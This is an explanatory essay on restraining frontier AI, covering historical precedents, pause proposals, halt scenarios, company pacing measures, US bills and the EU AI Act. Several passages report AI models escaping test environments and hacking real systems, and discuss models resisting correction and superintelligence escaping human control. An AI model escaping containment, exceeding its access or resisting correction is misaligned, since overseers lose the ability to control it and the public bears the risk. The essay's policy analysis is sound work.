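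A better comparison is between the next model and what people already have, including today's models and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. If these can provide most of the benefits people want, the case for building something far more capable is weaker. But nobody can list in advance what a more capable model would discover, so the comparison is partly a guess.

The question about harm is harder to answer. Churchgoers could weigh the convenience of a note-taking device against the loss of stillness because they would experience both. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI, so a developer cannot answer the question by asking its customers. Experts disagree about the odds of catastrophe, too. Two people who agree about every benefit could still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten million.

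Wang and colleagues' burden of proof is useful here because it determines what happens while people disagree. A developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before building it, without critics first having to prove that it was dangerous. Both of their reasons for a stricter standard apply, since the potential consequences are extremely severe and nobody can opt out. The drawback is that a safe and very useful model might not be built because its developer couldn't prove it was safe.

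The question about substituted problems is the closest to the critics' complaint about alignment. Training a model to give answers that people rate highly is a problem that suits a computer, but deciding who should control powerful AI is not. The question also applies to the promised benefits. Superintelligence might greatly increase food production, but the world already grows enough food, and people go hungry largely because of poverty and war. But if a model resists correction because of how its developers trained it, part of the real problem is in the model, so working on the model is not a substitution.

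### Will someone else build it?

If one company refuses to build a frontier AI system, the only effect may be that another company, perhaps a less careful one, builds it instead. A designer who decides against garden sensors, by contrast, need not worry much about a competitor selling them.

There is considerable evidence for this objection. When the large companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police, specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Palantir and other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

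In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military. OpenAI said it had secured similar limits, though critics doubted they were as strict. If those limits hold, the military changed supplier but is still bound by some of the terms that Anthropic had refused to give up.

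These refusals all came from sellers. Pittsburgh was the only possible customer for its predictive policing programme, so when it abandoned the programme, no other supplier could step in. A ban by a buyer or a government applies to every supplier at once. The city bans on facial recognition therefore mattered more than the companies' promises for as long as the cities enforced them, but no single buyer can shut out every supplier of frontier AI.

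The objection depends on how likely a rival is to do the work instead and how dangerous the rival's version would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if the company refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will take over the work. If the rival is equally careful, refusing lowers the overall risk from 10% to 9%. If the rival's version has a 12% chance of catastrophe, refusing raises the overall risk to 10.8%. In general, refusing reduces the risk if the chance of replacement multiplied by the replacement's risk is less than the original project's risk.

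That calculation assumes that only one of them builds. Often the rival is already building and will continue whatever the company does. Refusing then leaves one dangerous system instead of two, which is safer unless the careful company's AI would have protected people from the careless rival's. Much of the case for building AI at a safety-minded company rests on that possibility, or on the influence a leading company has over rules and rivals.

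The objection is also weakest for the leading company. Frontier models cost so much to train that few companies can replace a leader quickly, and a leader's success shows rivals what is possible and helps them raise money. Google kept its chatbots from the public until ChatGPT appeared, then hurried to release one. Each company can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but its own progress is part of the reason they would.

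### Duty, signal or rule

Whether refusing is pointless when someone else will do the work depends on the purpose of the refusal. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a laboratory offering George, an unemployed chemist, a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George abhors the work, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought it mattered that the work would be George's own doing, regardless of its effect on the total number of weapons. Tatman's list of things she will not build is a personal duty of this kind, so it isn't pointless just because somebody else is willing to build them. But a person with debts or a work visa may be unable to refuse, and if the most careful engineers leave a company, those who remain may take more risks.

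Refusal can also be a **signal**. Resigning is better evidence of real concern than a signature, because the employee gives up pay and influence. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced that he had left and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Coxon's resignation that September won partial agreement from Hubinger, who stayed. Resignations can inform politicians and colleagues even though the company fills the vacancy. They are less informative when people leave for several reasons, as Sharma did.

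Refusal is most ambitious when it is meant as a step towards a collective rule. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Neither company stopped. On medical advice, Trazzi ended his strike after about a week.

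Trazzi's demand addresses the objection about replacement, because a company that made a conditional promise would never have to stop alone. It also fits Grace's model of the arms race, in which the best choice at a moderate risk of catastrophe is to do whatever the rival does. Such a promise is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of sincerity, but if every leading company made one, they would have the beginnings of an agreement.

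A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with tens of thousands of others. Signing did not oblige anyone to leave a job or stop a project. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 likewise kept working while they asked for a way to slow down together. They treated supporting a common limit as a separate decision from refusing to do the work on their own, and a person can consistently want the limit while rejecting unilateral refusal.

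## Have societies held back valuable technologies before?

A shared limit on AI would require companies and governments to give up something they expect to be extremely valuable. Many people doubt this could happen, because they believe somebody will build any useful technology once it becomes possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops. Even if Bostrom is right, "eventually" could mean decades later, and that delay would matter a great deal to anyone who needs time to solve alignment.

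### A record that is easy to miscount

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas has also compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

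Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record. When a government gives up a technology because of its risks, people may later assume that the technology would never have worked.

One can also count too many cases. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them, which makes the case a weak precedent for AI policy. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to risk as well as cost, whereas Weinberg thought they were too difficult to be worth pursuing. Maas accepts that people often gave up a technology because they thought it was unworkable or too expensive, or because of political infighting. Treaties, public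 opinion or concern about risks seem to have been decisive in only a few cases, and these are the most relevant to AI.

The list also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to hold back.

### Two kinds of weapon

By 1969 the American military had approved seven biological agents for use in weapons and could produce 650 tons of agent a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). That November, President Nixon ended the offensive programme and promised to destroy the stockpile. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and that it took effect in March 1975. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

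Davis attributes Nixon's decision to politics, secret intelligence, new technology and the Vietnam War. The announcement gave the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the programme had failed to produce usable ones, but Davis says the opposite was true. Maas describes this kind of misreading. But the United States also had nuclear weapons, so it could give up biological ones and still threaten any enemy with destruction.

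The Soviet Union signed the treaty too, but regarded it as worthless and did not believe the Americans would disarm. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. It had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of any site's activity. Before 1985, the Soviet Union had plague warheads available for its intercontinental missiles.

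In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the accident only thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

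The treaty still has no formal system for checking compliance. Countries began negotiating a legally binding addition in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. Even so, biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty now has 190 member states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. It probably helped keep most of them from developing these weapons, but it did not stop a superpower from secretly building the largest programme known.

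Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. By Maas's count, countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A bomb is also hard to build because it requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult to make. Alliances also reduce the incentive to build one. West Germany and Japan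 had the industry to do so but could rely on American protection.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty has given up its weapons. The treaty has mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain those already in the lead.

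### Research that biologists held back

A month before the biological weapons treaty took effect, biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to handle a new technique. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that states organised the treaty, whereas individual scientists organised the meeting.

The technique was recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and her plan led to an earlier safety conference in 1973, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

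According to *Trust in Science*, Berg and other scientists published a letter in July 1974 calling for a temporary halt to two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell.

The Asilomar meeting partly lifted the halt in February 1975. The participants agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they recommended physical barriers and also biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization then played a key part in issuing guidelines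 on both sides of the Atlantic. Regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

In this case a restriction gave scientists time to develop a technical fix, which is what advocates of a temporary halt to AI hope a halt would do. But the scientists gave up little, because they expected to resume their experiments within months. The weakened bacteria also did not have to be smarter than the people containing them.

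Societies have held back human cloning for much longer. After researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce babies. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Few people want to do so, since infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. It would also be very dangerous for the child, because animal cloning often ends in miscarriage or early death.

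A related rule limits research on human embryos to their first 14 days. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. The rule still governs embryo research in most countries, including China, Japan and the United States, according to BBC Science Focus. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted a clear limit, because "everyone can count up to 14". A legal threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is attractive for the same reason.

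For about thirty years the rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. PoliticsHome reports that they now can, and many want a later limit. Britain's fertility regulator recommended 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews, and an independent ethics body has recommended 30, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. Support for the limit weakened once keeping it had serious drawbacks, much as happened with the city bans on facial recognition.

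### A warning before the technology exists

Mirror life is hypothetical life made from mirror images of the molecules found in every known organism. Some scientists wanted to create mirror bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly to make drugs that the body would break down slowly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

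In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, although some of them had spent years working towards that goal. They thought it might become possible within 10 to 30 years. Some of the scientists explained in Think Global Health that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that kill ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species.

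The scientists considered making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, so that any that escaped would starve. But once the bacteria existed, somebody with moderate training in molecular biology could remove this safeguard. The scientists concluded that nobody should build them. Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to make this comparison between a technical fix and not building at all. It was easier in this case because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without creating a living cell.

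The warning has had a considerable effect. The people who issued it know of nobody who is still trying to create mirror life. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar, fifty years after the original meeting there. It opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium.

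There was still no moratorium in February 2026, and scientists disagree about where one should begin. Ireland gives the example of a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could simplify drug manufacturing but would also bring mirror life closer. The evidence on how well mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is also uncertain. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that somebody may create mirror life anyway because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks, or want a weapon. There would be few reliable signs in advance. Restraint has worked so far, but nobody has yet been able to make mirror life.

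The biologists' timing helped with a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but cannot predict its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended introducing technologies gradually, keeping them flexible and learning from mistakes, but that is poor advice when the first mistake could be irreversible, so the biologists acted on a prediction. Governments face both halves of the dilemma with AI, because businesses already depend on today's models while the effects of superintelligence are still uncertain. Conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk may come too late, but acting now would mean restricting a profitable industry based on disputed forecasts.

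### How frontier AI compares

Restraint is easier when outsiders can see what people are doing, few people can do it, the expected profit or military gain is small, and good substitutes exist. In the table, 2 means a condition clearly held when people were deciding, 1 means it partly held, and 0 means it did not hold. The scores are rough judgements, and the conditions may not be equally important.

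| Technology | Visible | Few able to do it | Small gain | Good substitutes | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Most countries abstained, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | A pause of several months, then safety rules |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No confirmed births |
| Embryo research after 14 days | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The limit holds, under growing pressure |
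| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nine countries have them |
| Mirror life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No known attempts to create it since the warning |
| Frontier AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No binding international limit on development |

Frontier AI scores no better than nuclear weapons on any condition, and worse on visibility. Training a frontier model requires a large data centre, which is hard to hide from satellites. But an outsider cannot tell from the building whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, and checking this would require technical tools. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power, which would make a project easier to hide.

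Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. They depend on advanced chips from very few manufacturers, which gives governments some control, much as the scarcity of enriched uranium does with nuclear weapons. But unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied in minutes. Several companies publish capable models for anyone to download and modify, and governments cannot recall those copies.

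The expected gain from AI is the biggest obstacle to holding it back. Nuclear weapons offered military power but had no consumer market. Recombinant DNA promised large profits, but in 1974 no laboratory thought that pausing for a few months would leave its country defenseless against an enemy. AI offers both profit and power, and companies and governments are already spending enormous sums to get them.

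But this score depends on what leaders believe. As in Grace's model of the arms race, a leader who thought catastrophe likely enough would have no reason to race. Biologists broadly agree that mirror life would be a disaster for whoever made it. AI experts disagree about superintelligence, and some who take the danger seriously think they can control it.

Many uses of a more capable model have substitutes, but a government that fears a rival's AI may see no alternative to having its own. America's allies could do without nuclear weapons of their own because they trusted American protection, but no country yet offers a similar guarantee to countries that hold back on AI.

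Maas found other conditions that seem to have helped societies hold back technologies. Some abandoned technologies needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Some belonged to a single institution, which could cancel them, and some were unpopular. Maas thought in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. The contrast in profits is especially clear with mirror life, since a half-finished mirror cell earns its maker very little, while each new AI model can bring in revenue and attract investment for the next.

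This history gives people who hope to restrict AI some reason for encouragement. Governments and scientists have repeatedly held back technologies that others considered inevitable, sometimes at a real sacrifice, and Grace made a similar argument in her essay on slowing AI. Sceptics can reply that restraint lasted longest where the technology was of little use, as with cloning, or where nobody could yet build it, as with mirror life. None of these technologies had as many companies and governments pursuing it for both profit and power as AI does. Voluntary restraint by the leading AI companies is therefore unlikely to last. The sceptics' argument is weaker against an enforced agreement, since governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons despite their enormous military value.

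The usefulness of these precedents also depends on the purpose of the restriction. A restriction meant to give alignment researchers another ten years need not be permanent, and the nuclear case shows that even an agreement with several holdouts can delay the spread of a technology for decades. But if a single superintelligence could escape control and kill everyone, one successful violation during those ten years would be enough. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. The world survived that violation because Soviet leaders never ordered an attack, whereas an AI that had escaped human control could act without orders.

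## What are the alternatives to a technical fix, and how far have they got?

By December 2026, proposals for restricting AI ranged from a worldwide halt to a six-week delay at a single company. A few restrictions are law, others are promises that a company can withdraw, and the strongest have only been proposed.

### Not building

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

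No leading company paused, and Musk launched a frontier AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future machines and neglected harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. The signatories wanted engineering to continue during the pause, with companies spending the six months agreeing on safety rules and making existing models more reliable and better aligned.

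The same institute organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. This time the signatories wanted a prohibition with no time limit, to end only when there was both scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Requiring public support answers Pi's complaint that researchers never ask whether people want superintelligence, because even a proof of safety would not lift the ban without it.

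Critics can object that scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built something close to it, so the ban might never end. Supporters can reply that even a permanent ban would be acceptable for a technology that might kill everyone, and that the scientists who warned against mirror life set a similar burden of proof. The campaign group ControlAI calls for the same ban in *Superintelligent AI*, but no country has enacted one.

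Neither statement gives much detail on how a halt would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives more. Barnett and Scher, who work on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The table shows how dangerous they rated each one. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a global dictatorship.

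| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
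| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape control if anyone builds it soon. A national project would have to race ahead before its researchers knew how to control the AI they were building. They think the AI would end up with the power even if the United States won the race. Light-touch regulation does nothing about this danger, and it lets companies publish capable models that terrorists could use.

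Sabotage might keep AI weak for a while, but only if each project's security is strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere. An attack on a data centre could also start a war.

Their alternative begins with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere. Governments would monitor advanced chips, limit the publication of better algorithms and steer key researchers towards safer work. They might use the switch after an AI disaster, or earlier, since nobody can count on a warning. A short pause would give them time to arrange a longer moratorium, during which companies could still build narrow AI for medicine and other uses.

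Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They also say it is "not a complete strategy", because it has to last until researchers understand AI well enough to proceed, which could take decades. Even with a halt, they see a medium risk of lock-in, because a body that can stop AI everywhere would have a great deal of power. MIRI adds in its *Summary* of the paper that controlling chips is promising only because so few companies can make them.

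The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they favour the halt in one respect, because they assume governments have managed to set it up and enforce it. The researchers list the difficulty of doing so separately. A government choosing among the four policies also has to consider what happens if it tries for a halt and fails. A failed attempt that left some monitoring of chips in place would do little harm, but one in which careful countries stopped while reckless ones continued in secret might make things worse.

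The ratings also depend on assumptions about how hard alignment is. Someone who expects researchers to solve it within a few years would rate the risk of losing control lower in the other scenarios, and the halt would lose much of its advantage.

For this reason the off switch is easier to defend than the halt. People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe can all want the ability to stop, and MIRI recommends building the switch first if a halt is not yet politically feasible. Someone might abuse the switch, but MIRI thinks the risk is fairly low if many countries build it together before any of them has a decisive lead. Nobody has built it yet, and several of the tools it needs are still research projects.

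### Slowing down and holding back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. But he thought AI was now advancing so fast that companies had to slow down enough to steer it.

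In the essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

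Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for catching misuse were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. That matters because a model can do harm before any customer has used it. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems.

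The third measure is a waiting period. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. The wait would give testers a chance to find a fault in a model before it helps build its successor.

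Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping completely for six weeks would forgo about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have then. However, Anthropic has not stopped completely, and forecasters disagree about how far such a delay postpones dangerous AI.

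A delay can also shift effort towards alignment. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. If so, the pause is drawing people into technical safety work, the opposite of the crowding out that critics of alignment describe.

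Amodei wants governments to make such measures compulsory. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI more generally. A government could control the pace by rationing the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking models that reach a certain level of ability before their developers have matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, since it rewards a company for making its models safer.

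Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with many of these proposals but not with the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but answers that a leader has more influence, although a company in second place has some.

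Both could be partly right. Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices, and copying a safety practice sets a company back less than falling behind its competitors. Rivals will therefore probably adopt testing methods and evaluators more readily than long delays.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment.

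*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for a series of limits on AI capability. OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, though companies disagree about whether this is a good measure. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

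Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies responsible for it. OpenAI answers that without shared rules, a careful company will fall behind its rivals. In September, when one of its agents broke out of a test environment, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

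Unlike the 2025 statement, these proposals would let a company go on to superintelligence as soon as it showed that its safeguards were good enough, whether or not the public wanted it. Amodei and Altman would therefore make development wait for technical safety work, rather than offer an alternative to that work. Selbst and colleagues would still ask who had considered not building superintelligence even if it were safe. OpenAI partly acknowledges this question by saying that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it does not say how society would decide.

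### Binding rules in the United States

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

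Congress has been slower. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Since then, members have put forward three proposals for frontier AI that are more ambitious. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

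*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows the main differences.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
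|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No licence, and no binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders to halt |
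| Liability | Transformer mentions no new rules | Transformer mentions no new rules | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of the research. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. He says the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach to new models into law.

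Liability makes developers pay for harm, which gives them a reason to be careful even about dangers no regulator has thought of. But it works poorly against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its own value, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and he opposes letting companies use compliance with regulation as a defence in court. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

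The usual objection to binding American rules is that they would help China. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, particularly by restricting chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions. This is a fair answer for a delay of a few months but a weaker one for a long halt, because he puts the American lead at no more than a year in most cases.

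Timing is a more practical problem. The government could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. At the present rate of progress, the regulator would be dealing with very different models from the ones the act was written for.

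It is also unclear whether any of the bills can pass. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three members of each party as original backers of the July bill, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. Democrats take control of the House in January, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has said AI regulation will be a top priority, but a bill would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

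### What Europe already requires

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing general rules into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation, help other businesses understand the models they build on, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies may follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code includes loss of control among the risks to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed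 it in 2025, but Meta refused.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Union already has a limited version of the blocking power that the American bills would create.

Companies have complained that the act is burdensome and may leave Europe further behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Supporters can reply that the strictest duties apply to a few very rich developers, which already do much of what the act requires.

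People who worry about superintelligence have a different complaint. The act applies mainly when a company puts a model on the European market, so it does little to restrict a model that an American or Chinese company keeps for its own research. That is a serious gap if the greatest danger comes from AI that helps its developer build more AI. European regulators could make a dangerous model less profitable to build, but could not stop anyone outside Europe from building one.

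### Changing who is in charge

Another way to restrain AI companies is to change who owns them or who appoints their directors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit foundation still appoints the company's board after a reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. In 2023, Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors.

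These arrangements give someone other than investors the legal authority to say no, but it is less certain whether directors can use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without employees. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days.

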